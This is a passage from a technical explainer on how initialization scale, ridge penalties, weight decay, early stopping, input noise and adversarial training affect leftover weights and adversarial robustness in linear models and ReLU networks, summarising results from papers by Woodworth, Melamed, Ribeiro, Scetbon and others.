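When inputs do vary, the solution depends on α. Let Gᵢ be the gradient with respect to wᵢ, added up over training. Gradient flow gives uᵢ = α exp(−2Gᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(2Gᵢ), so

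wᵢ = −2α² sinh(4Gᵢ).

The vector of the Gᵢ is a combination of training inputs, so the vector with entries arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) is one too. From this, Woodworth and colleagues prove that, if training reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the minimum-L2 solution. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, which is nearly proportional to |z|, so a very small α leads towards the minimum-L1 solution.

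The earlier training point x = (2, 1) with target 1 shows the difference. If the second input is always half the first, the model can fit the target using the first input alone, so the second is redundant.

| Starting value α | Weight on first input | Weight on redundant input | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 1.87 | 2.12 |
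| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.4996 | 0.0007 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A smaller α improves robustness to L-infinity attacks but makes the model slightly less robust to L2 attacks, as the dual norms predict.

The necessary scale can be much smaller when the inputs are almost equally useful. For x = (1, 0.9) with target 1, α must be about 10⁻¹⁰ to bring the weight on the second input down to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues prove a general guarantee that requires an even smaller α. With 101 inputs and a minimum L1 norm of 1, it guarantees an L1 norm within 10% of the minimum only for α below about 10⁻⁴³⁹. Many problems get that close with a much larger α, but the paper also shows that some need an exponentially small one. By contrast, α = 6.8 is enough to come within 10% of the smallest squared L2 norm when the minimum L2 norm is also 1.

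Extra layers make the minimum-L1 solution easier to reach. If wᵢ = uᵢ^D − vᵢ^D with D ≥ 3, the limits for small and large initialization are the same as with two layers, but the initialization scale α needs to be only polynomially small to get close to the minimum-L1 solution. For x = (1, 0.9) and D = 3, α = 0.027 reduces the weight on the second input to 0.01.

A small start can also reduce test error when few inputs matter. If only k of d true weights are nonzero, the minimum-L1 solution needs on the order of k log d examples to predict well, compared with d for the minimum-L2 solution. But a smaller α brings the start closer to the saddle point, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest α that still predicts well.

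The relative sizes of the starting weights matter too, even when the effective weights start at zero. Suppose α is large and the pair of weights for the second input starts at 2α instead of α. For the training point (2, 1), the solution changes from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.5). This difference disappears as α tends to zero. For the related model wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that making one factor much larger than the other initially pushes the model towards its large-scale behaviour, even if their product stays the same.

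The L1 preference comes from giving each input its own weights. In the fully connected two-layer model, shrinking every starting weight shrinks W₀ while a∞ stays finite. The term P W₀ᵀ a∞ therefore shrinks too, and the model approaches the minimum-L2 solution instead.

### Starting with zero output but nonzero weights

Starting uᵢ and vᵢ at the same value is one way to make a model's initial output zero without making all its weights zero. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses two more general methods. One gives every hidden unit a copy with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that their initial contributions cancel. The other subtracts the initial output and trains f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀), where θ is all the weights and θ₀ is their initial values.

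In models with more than two layers, copying only the last hidden layer has a drawback. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, show that the starting gradients then cancel in all the layers before the last two. Their antisymmetrical initialisation copies the whole network and trains

(1/√2) [f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)],

with θ and θ′ starting at the same values. The output starts at zero, and the factor 1/√2 keeps the initial training dynamics the same as in the original network.

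Zhang and colleagues analyse the benefit for networks whose weights barely move during training, so that the output is almost linear in the weights. A nonzero starting function f₀ then adds

f₀ − (the fit to f₀ at the training inputs)

to the trained model. For a single-layer linear model, this is exactly the contribution of the untrained component. If f₀ is random with mean zero, it raises the average squared test error, just as random starting weights do. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the antisymmetrical start gave a much lower test error than the original start and also trained faster.

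These methods remove the starting output but not everything that training adds along absent directions. In the earlier wide two-layer model, with h = 10,000, subtracting the starting output reduces the typical effective weight on a dead input from about 0.012 to 0.005 and raises the L-infinity distance from 0.51 to 0.73. The remaining weight on dead inputs comes from changes in a. The correction matters more if all the starting weights are ten times larger. It then reduces the typical effective weight on a dead input from about 1 to 0.005 and raises the distance from about 0.01 to about 0.71.

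With larger starting weights, a smaller relative change in the weights is enough to fit the data, so the model behaves almost like its linear approximation around the start. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training. It makes neural networks easier to analyse but can reduce their accuracy. In their experiments, a wide version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 61.7% with lazy training.

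### Sign descent escapes the saddle point faster

The slow escape from zero depends on the optimiser. Under sign descent with fixed-size steps, w reaches 0.5 before time 0.8 in all four models in the first table, although the step sizes of sign descent and gradient descent are not directly comparable.

*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) analyses this difference in diagonal models with any number of layers. Suppose an effective weight is the product of two factors that start at λ and 0. The gradient for the zero factor is proportional to λ, so under gradient flow the product at first changes at a rate proportional to λ². Under sign descent the rate is proportional to λ, which is a hundred times faster when λ = 0.01. With L factors, one starting at zero and the rest at λ, the rate is proportional to λ^(2(L−1)) under gradient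 flow and λ^(L−1) under sign descent.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that this helps explain why Adam, which behaves much like sign descent, often works better than stochastic gradient descent for fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 with a small step size, stochastic gradient descent reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. With a larger, tuned step size, stochastic gradient descent reached 94%, so most of the gap came from the small step size.

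Faster escape does not guarantee less weight on redundant inputs. For the training point (2, 1), the gradients for both weights have the same sign, so sign descent changes the weights equally. If they start equal, the solution is (1/3, 1/3) for any α and any number of layers, as in the single-layer model. With more data, the signs can differ, and then depth can matter. In a classification experiment with 80 examples and few nonzero true weights, Jacobs and colleagues found that Adam recovered the true weights better in deeper diagonal models.

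*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies both optimisers in a wider class of models that includes layered linear models. In this class, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The paper lists the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

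## Does penalising the size of the weights solve the problem?

A ridge penalty removes the untrained component and leads to the same final weights from every start. But it works slowly and also shrinks useful weights on inputs that vary little. Training on adversarial examples penalises the dual norm of the weights instead, which can remove leftover weights much faster. Each method protects best against attacks in the norm it matches, and can leave a model vulnerable to attacks in other norms.

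### Ridge has one solution, whatever the start

Under the squared loss, ridge training minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty curves upwards in every direction, so for any positive λ the sum has exactly one minimiser. The gradient is zero there, which means that

λw = −(1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The right-hand side is a combination of training inputs, so the minimiser lies in the data subspace. The minimiser for the logistic loss also lies there, because removing the part of w outside the data subspace shortens w without changing any training output.

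Outside the data subspace, only the penalty contributes to the gradient, so each step multiplies the untrained component by (1 − ηλ). Along a direction in which the data have variance s, the weight ends at s/(s + λ) times the value that would fit best without a penalty. A larger λ therefore shrinks the untrained component faster but also shrinks the trained weights more. The table shows this trade-off for η = 0.1.

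| Penalty λ | Steps to cut the untrained component to 1% | Useful weight kept, variance 1 | Useful weight kept, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 460,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 46,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 460 | 91% | 9% |

In the running example with λ = 0.01, the L-infinity distance is 0.21 after 1,000 steps, 0.50 after 2,300 and 0.91 after 4,600. The penalty helps even more with the logistic loss. The first weight settles at about 3.4 while the other hundred keep shrinking, and the distance reaches 0.9 after about 3,300 steps. Without a penalty, reaching 0.9 would take about 10⁴⁰ steps of the same size.

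One way to avoid the trade-off is to train with the penalty for a while and then remove it. The useful weights then grow back to their best-fitting values, while the untrained component stays as small as the penalty made it. With λ = 0.01, the penalty shrinks a useful weight on an input of variance 0.01 to 50% of its best-fitting value. Once the penalty is removed, the weight reaches 99.5% of that value in another 4,600 steps.

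A permanent penalty has the different benefit of limiting how much noise the model fits along directions in which the inputs vary little. In the earlier dataset with 10,000 examples and a hundred irrelevant inputs of ±0.01, setting λ = 0.01 raises the final L-infinity distance from 0.11 to 0.93.

### The most accurate penalty can be zero or negative

If the labels are an exact linear function of the inputs and the examples span every direction, training without a penalty finds the true weights. Any positive penalty then only adds error, so the best value of λ is zero.

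The best value can even be negative when there are far more weights than examples. In that case, the ridge solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

Suppose the inputs include a huge number of weakly varying directions with total variance T. These add about T to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and almost nothing to the off-diagonal entries, so they act like a penalty. The weights along the strongly varying directions are therefore shrunk as if the penalty were λ + T/n. If T/n alone shrinks them too much, a negative λ improves accuracy by cancelling some of that shrinkage.

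For example, suppose the label noise in the earlier dataset, which has 1,000 examples and a million irrelevant inputs of ±0.001 (T = 1), had a standard deviation of only 0.01. The built-in penalty is 0.001, and the most accurate λ is about −0.0004. This λ reduces the squared error on new inputs from about 1.2 millionths to 0.7 millionths. But it also makes the model less robust, because the weights store more noise, which reduces the L2 distance to the boundary from 0.95 to 0.87.

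With a negative penalty, each step of gradient descent multiplies the untrained component of the weights by slightly more than 1, so the component grows without limit if it starts at a nonzero value.

### Weight decay under Adam

A ridge penalty and weight decay are the same under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam.

If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient. For a dead input, the whole gradient is λw. Adam divides this gradient by its typical size, so λ cancels out. With η = 0.001, a starting weight of 0.1 almost disappears within a few hundred steps for almost any λ.

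Decoupled weight decay, used in the optimiser AdamW, shrinks the weights separately from the rescaled gradient step. Each step then multiplies a dead input's weight by (1 − ηλ), as under gradient descent. But Adam's step size η is usually small, so the weight shrinks slowly. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, it takes about 460,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

The two methods can also end at different weights. In the earlier dataset, every example is y × (1, 0.01, …, 0.01), and Adam from a zero start gives all 101 weights the value 0.5 and an L-infinity distance of 0.02. With a small penalty in the loss, the minimiser lies in the data subspace, so if Adam converges, the distance rises to about 0.5. With decoupled decay, the distance stays at 0.02, because the decay and the rescaled step are the same for all 101 weights and so keep them equal.

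### Penalising the distance from a pretrained start

A designer who wants a fine-tuned model to keep what it learned earlier can use the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights towards the pretrained weights w₀ instead of zero. Substituting v = w − w₀ gives an ordinary ridge problem for v, with labels y − Xw₀. The solution for v lies in the data subspace, so the final weights keep the whole untrained component of w₀.

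In the earlier delivery example, the pretrained model has a rainfall weight of 3 and the new city's data contain no rain. Penalising the distance from the starting weights keeps this weight at 3, whereas ordinary weight decay slowly reduces it to zero. Which is better depends on how much rain slows deliveries in the new city. A distance penalty leaves the pretrained weights unchanged in directions absent from the new data, so it gives no protection there against an attacker who knows the published weights.

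### Early stopping resembles ridge only from a zero start

Stopping training early also keeps weights small. Under gradient flow from zero, the weight along a direction of variance s at time t is a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of its best-fitting value. With ridge and λ = 1/t, the fraction is st/(1 + st). When st is 0.1, these fractions are 9.5% and 9.1%. When st is 1, they are 63% and 50%, and when it is 10, they are nearly 100% and 91%. The early-stopped weight is at least as large as the ridge weight and at most about 30% larger. With a step size of η = 0.1, stopping after 1,000 steps therefore has roughly the same effect as ridge with λ = 0.01.

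From any other start, the same fractions describe how far each weight has moved from its starting value, so early stopping approximates a penalty on the weights' distance from their starting values w₀, not on their size. In the running example with random starting weights, early stopping leaves the hundred weights at ±0.1.

### How robust is early stopping?

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, ask whether gradient descent from zero passes through a robust model during training. They consider linear regression with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. The inputs vary at least a little in every direction, so the analysis covers directions in which they vary weakly, but not those in which they don't vary at all.

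Let A be the model's typical (root-mean-square) error on unaltered inputs, compared with the true weights w\*. Let B be the attack size times the dual norm of the model's weights. The average squared error under attack is then

A² + B² + 1.6AB,

where 1.6 is twice the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. Long training reduces A but usually increases B. When the attack is weak, the true weights are the best choice. When it is stronger, shorter weights do better, and the error of fully trained weights can be many times the lowest possible.

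Under L2 attacks of any size, stopping gradient descent at the right time gives an error at most 1.6862 times the lowest that any linear model can achieve. Xing and colleagues had already shown that some ridge solution is always optimal against L2 attacks. The model stopped at time t has an A no larger than that of ridge with λ = 1/t, and a B at most about 1.2985 times as large, so its error under attack is at most 1.2985², or about 1.686, times that of ridge. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, early stopping is exactly optimal.

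The guarantee fails for other attacks. Suppose there are two independent inputs of variance 1, and the true weights are (0.1, 1). The attacker can change the first input by up to 10 or the second by up to 0.1, or combine smaller changes to both. Formally, the attack has a Mahalanobis norm, a version of the L2 norm that gives directions different costs; here the limit is

√(δ₁²/100 + 100δ₂²) ≤ 1.

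The weights (0, 1) have an error under attack of only 0.036, because they put no weight on the input that the attacker can easily change. But gradient descent from zero moves in a straight line towards (0.1, 1), because the two inputs vary equally. The lowest error on this line is 0.91, about 25 times as high. Scetbon and Dohmatob replace the 100 by a number m and the true weights by (1/√m, 1), and prove that the ratio between the two errors grows without limit as m increases.

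A similar failure has been proved for L-infinity attacks with many inputs. For example, suppose one true weight is 1 and another 10,000 are 0.001, all inputs have variance 1, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Keeping only the large weight gives an error of about 0.036 under attack, but the best early-stopped model has an error of 0.97.

The corrected method, GD+, transforms the inputs before training so that the attack becomes an ordinary L2 attack. In the two-input example, it multiplies the first input by 0.1 and the second by 10. The weight on the second input then trains 10,000 times faster than the weight on the first, so training can stop before the model learns to use the first input. The transformation restores the guarantee of 1.6862 for all Mahalanobis attacks.

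No such transformation turns an L-infinity attack into an L2 attack. If the inputs are uncorrelated, some transformation and stopping time still come within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum, but they can be hard to find. Scetbon and Dohmatob therefore propose a two-stage method that works for any norm. The first stage estimates the true weights and the covariance of the inputs. The second finds the weights that minimise (A + B)², which is easier to minimise than the exact error and never more than 1.1124 times as large. With enough data, the result is within this factor of the optimum.

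For L-infinity attacks on uncorrelated inputs, the second stage moves each estimated weight towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to its input's variance, and sets the weight to zero if this move would change its sign. Weights on weak inputs therefore often become zero. As with ridge, this reduces accuracy if a weak input is useful.

### How the penalty changes the tilt of the boundary

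In classification, penalising the size of the weights improves robustness even though multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't move the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin explain this by writing the output as ‖w‖ times the signed distance to the boundary, so the length of w determines how the loss depends on that distance.

If w is long, correctly classified points contribute almost nothing to the logistic loss, while misclassified points contribute in proportion to their distance from the boundary. Training therefore concentrates on the errors, and the boundary may tilt sharply to fit a few unusual points. If w is very short, the loss is close to

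log 2 − ½‖w‖ × (average signed distance).

All the points then count equally, and training maximises their average distance from the boundary. The weight vector points from one class mean to the other, as in the nearest-centroid classifier, so dead pixels get no weight.

Tanay and Griffin illustrated this by training support vector machines on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 penalty strengths. Training error was lowest with weak penalties, average distance was largest with strong ones, and test error was lowest in between. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the data varied little. Comparing 7 and 9 with 0 and 1 shows that the effect depended on how hard the two digits were to separate. Very strong penalties could also make the constant term badly wrong, which led to high error rates for 1 against 8.

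### Adversarial training is a dual-norm penalty

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst perturbed version within the attack limit. For a linear model, there is a simple formula for the result. A perturbation of size at most ε can change the output by any amount between −ε‖w‖\* and +ε‖w‖\*. In regression, the worst change increases the existing error, so the squared loss on one example becomes

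½(|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖\*)².

In classification, the worst change lowers y w·x, so the logistic loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖\*)).

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for convex losses. The loss now depends on every weight, including those on dead inputs, because the perturbed examples have nonzero values in those inputs. Those weights therefore receive gradients.

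In the running example, an L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 pushes every dead input's weight towards zero. Under the squared loss with η = 0.1, these weights reach zero in about 15 steps, whereas ridge with λ = 0.01 takes 4,600 steps to shrink them to 1% of their starting values. Under the attack, the weights then keep jumping across zero by about 0.001, because the slope of the L1 norm changes sign there. A smaller step size reduces these jumps.

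### Below a threshold, the minimum-norm solution is already optimal

In the running example, adversarial training doesn't shrink the useful weight at all when ε is below 1. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general result for linear regression with independent training examples and more weights than examples. The exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

ε ≤ 1 / (n‖a‖∞).

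Here a is the vector that maximises a·y while keeping the attack norm of Xᵀa at most 1. Each entry of a measures how quickly the norm of the solution changes as the corresponding label changes. The threshold is therefore low if a small change in some label changes the norm a lot. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) had shown in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that some positive threshold exists, but they did not give its exact value.

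For a single training point x, the threshold is the size of x in the attack norm, and above it the best weights jump straight to zero. With x = (2, 1) and target 1, adversarial training against L-infinity attacks gives the weights (0.5, 0) for every ε below 2. Against L2 attacks, it gives (0.4, 0.2) for every ε below 2.24. Coordinate descent and gradient descent, respectively, found these same weights when started from zero. With adversarial training, the attack norm determines the solution, regardless of the optimiser and starting point.

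Ridge reaches the minimum-L2 solution only in the limit as λ goes to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ridge's training error approached zero gradually as the penalty weakened, while adversarial training's error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. They found the same difference between the lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared loss, and L-infinity adversarial training.

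An exact fit also reproduces label noise, so adversarial training with a small ε doesn't prevent a model from storing it. In the earlier dataset with 1,000 examples, a million weak inputs and label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the L2 threshold is about 0.01. Any smaller ε gives the same solution as ordinary training from zero, with an L2 distance of only 0.30, so ε must be above the threshold to improve on this.

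Adversarial training behaves more like an ordinary penalty when ε is larger. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from L-infinity adversarial training were almost identical to those from the lasso as the strength varied. Unlike a suitable lasso penalty, a suitable ε doesn't depend on the amount of label noise, which is a practical advantage of adversarial training. However, the best ε for training did not always equal the size of the attack in the test.

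### Adversarial training on separable data

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies adversarial training for classification with the exponential loss. If ε is larger than the largest margin of any linear classifier, measured in the attack norm, no linear model can classify every perturbed training point correctly. The loss then has a unique finite minimiser, which is also the minimiser for ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. If ε is smaller than that margin, the weights grow without limit, as in ordinary training, and only their direction converges.

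For L2 attacks, adversarial training approaches the same maximum-margin classifier as ordinary gradient descent, but it can do so much faster. If ε is set just below the margin, by an amount that depends on the planned number of steps T, the gap to the limit shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/log T. Training is faster because ε‖w‖ is subtracted from every yᵢ w·xᵢ, which keeps the loss high, and the updates large, until the weights are much longer. Choosing ε this way requires knowing the margin beforehand.

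The proof of the faster rate assumes that the support vectors span the whole input space, so it doesn't cover data with absent directions. In the running example, an L2 attack still shrinks the untrained weights, which would otherwise stay fixed. With ε = 0.5, they eventually shrink in proportion to 1/w₁ as the first weight, w₁, grows.

L-infinity attacks have a stronger effect. With the logistic loss, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the weights on the dead inputs reach zero in about 20 steps. In general, gradient descent under L-infinity attacks converges to the classifier with the largest L2 margin on the perturbed data. Li and colleagues show that this classifier is a compromise between a small L2 norm and a small L1 norm, and that it approaches the maximum L-infinity margin as ε approaches that margin.

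The theorem of Li and colleagues holds only for very small steps. Feng and Paudice remove this restriction and prove that L-infinity adversarial training on the logistic loss converges to the same direction with any constant step size. The result holds from any fixed starting point, provided that some linear model can classify all the perturbed points correctly. The gap to the limit shrinks like (log log t)/log t, and they give a dataset for which this rate is exact.

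But they also prove that convergence can take arbitrarily long. For any ε below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. The dataset has a single training point, whose first input is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ inputs are all tiny and equal. The weights on the tiny inputs keep jumping across zero, as in the running example, but there are so many of them that their combined effect outweighs the progress on the first input. With a very small step size, the jumps are harmless, but then the first weight hardly grows in T steps. If training continues forever, the loss rises at infinitely many steps, even though the direction of the weights converges.

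### Weight decay versus adversarial training on MNIST

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, return to the earlier logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, and again let the attacker change every pixel by 0.25. They started the weights of some models at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which is nearly zero at the border pixels.

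| Model | Error, unaltered images | Error, attack of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of averages, no further training | 5.2% | 60% |
| Same start, trained with L2 penalty | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, strong L2 penalty | 4% | 64% |
| Random start, strong L1 penalty | 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | 4% | 29% |

Nearly all the gain in the third row came before training, so it is stronger evidence that a good start helps than that the penalty does. A strong L2 penalty led to almost the same result from random starts, which is better evidence for the penalty. The L1 penalty did better still, as expected for an L-infinity attack, because L1 is the dual of the L-infinity norm. A very strong L1 penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%, slightly below that of adversarial training.

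Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer the L2 penalty. They attacked the adversarially trained model by setting the pixels with the most extreme weights to full brightness. Changing about 20 pixels reduced its accuracy to chance. The undefended model withstood this attack but not the L-infinity one, and the model with an L2 penalty was reasonably robust to both. This fits the theory of dual norms, because training against L-infinity attacks favours a small L1 norm, which tends to concentrate the weight on a few pixels. An attacker who can make large changes to a few pixels then needs to change only those.

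Tanay and Griffin also argue that adversarial training is unstable at large ε. It shifts every point towards the wrong side of the boundary, and if ε is too large, most points count as misclassified. Training failed at ε = 0.5. But if an attacker can change every pixel by that much, they can turn all the images the same grey, so no classifier could succeed. The few-pixel attack is a stronger argument for preferring L2 regularisation, but it matters only if such attacks are a realistic threat. For neural networks, Tanay and Griffin found that L2 regularisation helped less as the models became more nonlinear.

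### Adding noise to the inputs

A simpler way to make the loss depend on every weight is to add fresh random noise z to each training input at every step. If each entry of z is independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared loss on one example is

½(w·x − y)² + ½σ²‖w‖².

Training with random noise of standard deviation σ is exactly ridge regression with λ = σ². Noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives λ = 0.01, with the same trade-off between useful and leftover weights. Random noise is a weaker defence than adversarial training against L-infinity attacks because random changes mostly cancel, so training with them penalises the L2 norm of the weights rather than the much larger L1 norm.

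The match with ridge is exact only on average. If each step in the running example uses one noisy input, with σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the weights on the dead inputs keep fluctuating around zero, with a typical size of about 0.02. The L-infinity distance is then about 0.35, compared with nearly 1 under ridge. Averaging each gradient over 100 noisy copies reduces the fluctuations to about 0.002 and raises the distance to about 0.84.

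For the logistic loss, small noise adds a penalty of about ½σ²‖w‖² multiplied by the curvature of the loss at w·x. This curvature is close to zero when the model is confident, so the noise, unlike a ridge penalty, has little effect on leftover weights late in training.

Noise can also differ between inputs. If input j gets noise of variance σⱼ², the penalty becomes ½Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ². A designer who knows that the border pixels are irrelevant can add noise only to them, which removes their weights without shrinking the useful ones.

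## Do neural networks show the same effect?

Neural networks partly show the same effect. The first layer keeps its starting weights along directions absent from the training data, as a linear model does, and an attacker can use those weights to change predictions. Smaller starting weights and weight decay both reduce this weakness. But real images lie only roughly in a subspace, and training can also make a network fragile along directions in which the data does vary, a problem that a better starting point does not fix.

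### The first layer keeps its starting weights

Melamed and colleagues analyse a network with m hidden units and the output

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum wᵢ·x and passes it on only if it is positive, in which case the unit is called active. This cut-off at zero is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The entries of each wᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, and each uᵢ is +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the wᵢ but not the uᵢ. All the training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ absent directions.

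For a single example, the gradient with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x if the unit is active and zero if it is not. Every update therefore lies in the data subspace, so the component of wᵢ orthogonal to that subspace never changes.

Near an input x₀ in the subspace, the network is linear, and its slope is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active units. Outside the subspace, this is a sum of k independent random vectors, where k is the number of active units. Each vector has ℓ entries of variance 1/(md), so the squared length of the sum averages kℓ/(md). Theorem 4.1 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the slope outside the subspace has length at least

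√(kℓ / 2md).

In the running example, d is 101 and ℓ is 100. If half the hidden units are active, the leftover slope has a typical length of 0.70, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.50 with probability 99.8%. A linear model with the same random start has a leftover slope of length 1, so the ReLU network does only slightly better.

### One perturbation for every input

A steep slope at x₀ does not prove that a small perturbation can change the prediction, because hidden units switch on and off as the input moves. Theorem 5.1 therefore constructs a perturbation. If the output at x₀ is positive, the attacker adds up the untrained components of the units with negative uᵢ, subtracts those of the units with positive uᵢ, and moves the input in the resulting direction.

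This sum includes the untrained component of each negative unit. That component has a squared length of about ℓ/d, so the move raises the unit's weighted sum in proportion to ℓ/d. The other units' components are nearly perpendicular to it and together contribute only about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the weighted sums of all the negative units rise and those of all the positive units fall, so the output falls. Following the gradient instead would account only for the units active at x₀, and could activate others whose effect the proof cannot bound.

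The same direction works for every input in the subspace. Only the sign and the length depend on x₀, and the length is at most

8√2 |N(x₀)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units that push against the current prediction.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d). For 784-pixel images, this allows at most three hidden units, and a network with 100 hidden units needs about 64,000 absent directions. Melamed and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique. The constants in the bound are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and push against the prediction, the bound is at least 45 times the output.

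The bound grows with the output, as it does for a linear model. Melamed and colleagues argue that the output soon stops growing, because once the smallest yᵢN(xᵢ) reaches about log²d, the gradient is too small for any realistic number of steps to increase the output much. When d is very large, log²d is far below √d, the typical length of an input. At d = 784, however, log²d is 44 and √d is 28, so the argument applies only to inputs with many more dimensions.

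### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation β, Theorem 6.1 limits the slope outside the subspace to

β√(2kℓ/m),

again with high probability. Setting β to 1/(d√2), instead of the standard 1/√d, brings the slope down to at most 1/√d. Cancelling an output of 1 then takes a perturbation of length about √d, as long as the input itself.

This theorem covers only the slope at x₀, but the result extends to larger moves because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its weighted sum does. A perturbation z outside the subspace can change the network's output by at most about β(√m + √ℓ)‖z‖, which also shrinks in proportion to β. Small starting weights can stall training in layered linear models, but they do not here because the second layer stays fixed at nonzero values.

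An L2 penalty multiplies the untrained components by (1 − ηλ) at each step, exactly as in a linear model. For 784 inputs, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, about 3,700 steps are enough to lower the limit on the slope to 1/√d.

Melamed and colleagues tested how the size of the starting weights affects a three-layer network by dividing only the first layer's starting weights by a chosen factor. One dataset was random points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional input space. The other was MNIST projected onto 32 principal components. They attacked 200 random points within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction. As the starting weights shrank, the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace hardly changed.

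Only the starting scale differed between these networks, so the experiment is good evidence that leftover weights caused the fragility. It also suggests that the effect still occurs when all the layers are trained. Melamed and colleagues trained every layer of networks with two and five layers in smaller experiments with seven points on a line in the plane. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding an L2 penalty, moved the decision boundary much further from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line.

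Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, compared different starts in graph neural networks, which combine the features of each item with those of the items linked to it. They report differences in robustness of up to 50% between starts. Their theory limits the effect of an attack by a product with one factor per layer,

2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W\*‖,

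where t is the number of epochs, W₀ is the layer's starting weights and W\* is the weights that training approaches. A sharper version grows much more slowly with t when the steps are small.

The experiments are better evidence than this bound, which rises with the starting weights whether or not the actual damage does. The bound also rises with training time, whereas longer training makes leftover weights less important in a linear classifier on separable data. However, the starting weights influence everything a network learns, so the differences measured in the experiments may not come from directions absent from the data.

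### How close are real images to a subspace?

The theorems of Melamed and colleagues cover L2 attacks on two-layer networks when only one layer is trained and the data lie exactly in a subspace. Real images lie only approximately in a subspace. The top 86 principal directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST, and the top 98 account for the same share in CIFAR-10.

The 631 MNIST directions that share the last 5% of the variance each hold, on average, about 1/130 as much as the average direction among the strongest 86. For CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 1/520. In a linear model, the weights along these weak directions would therefore train about 130 times more slowly on MNIST and 520 times more slowly on CIFAR-10. They would stay near their starting values in a short training run, but in a very long one, fitted noise could replace those values. Some directions are weaker still, and the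 dead pixels do not vary at all.

Many researchers think that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension than the input space. Curvature can remove the untrained component completely. For example, if the training points lie on a circle in the plane, a step towards or away from the centre leaves the circle at every point. But the points together span the whole plane, so no part of a weight vector goes untrained. Melamed and colleagues pose the curved case as an open problem, asking when a small perturbation perpendicular to the manifold can change the prediction.

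The slope is also a poor guide to larger attacks on modern networks. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measured how far an image can change before a linear prediction of the network's response is noticeably wrong. In three trained image networks, the typical limit was only 0.12 to 0.16 grey levels, on a scale of 256. Attacks are commonly allowed to change an image by up to 8 grey levels. Before training, the limits ranged from 0.26 to 13.2, so training removed nearly all of the difference between the networks. Adversarial training made the slope smaller but barely extended the range over which the linear prediction was accurate.

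### A boundary that clings to the data

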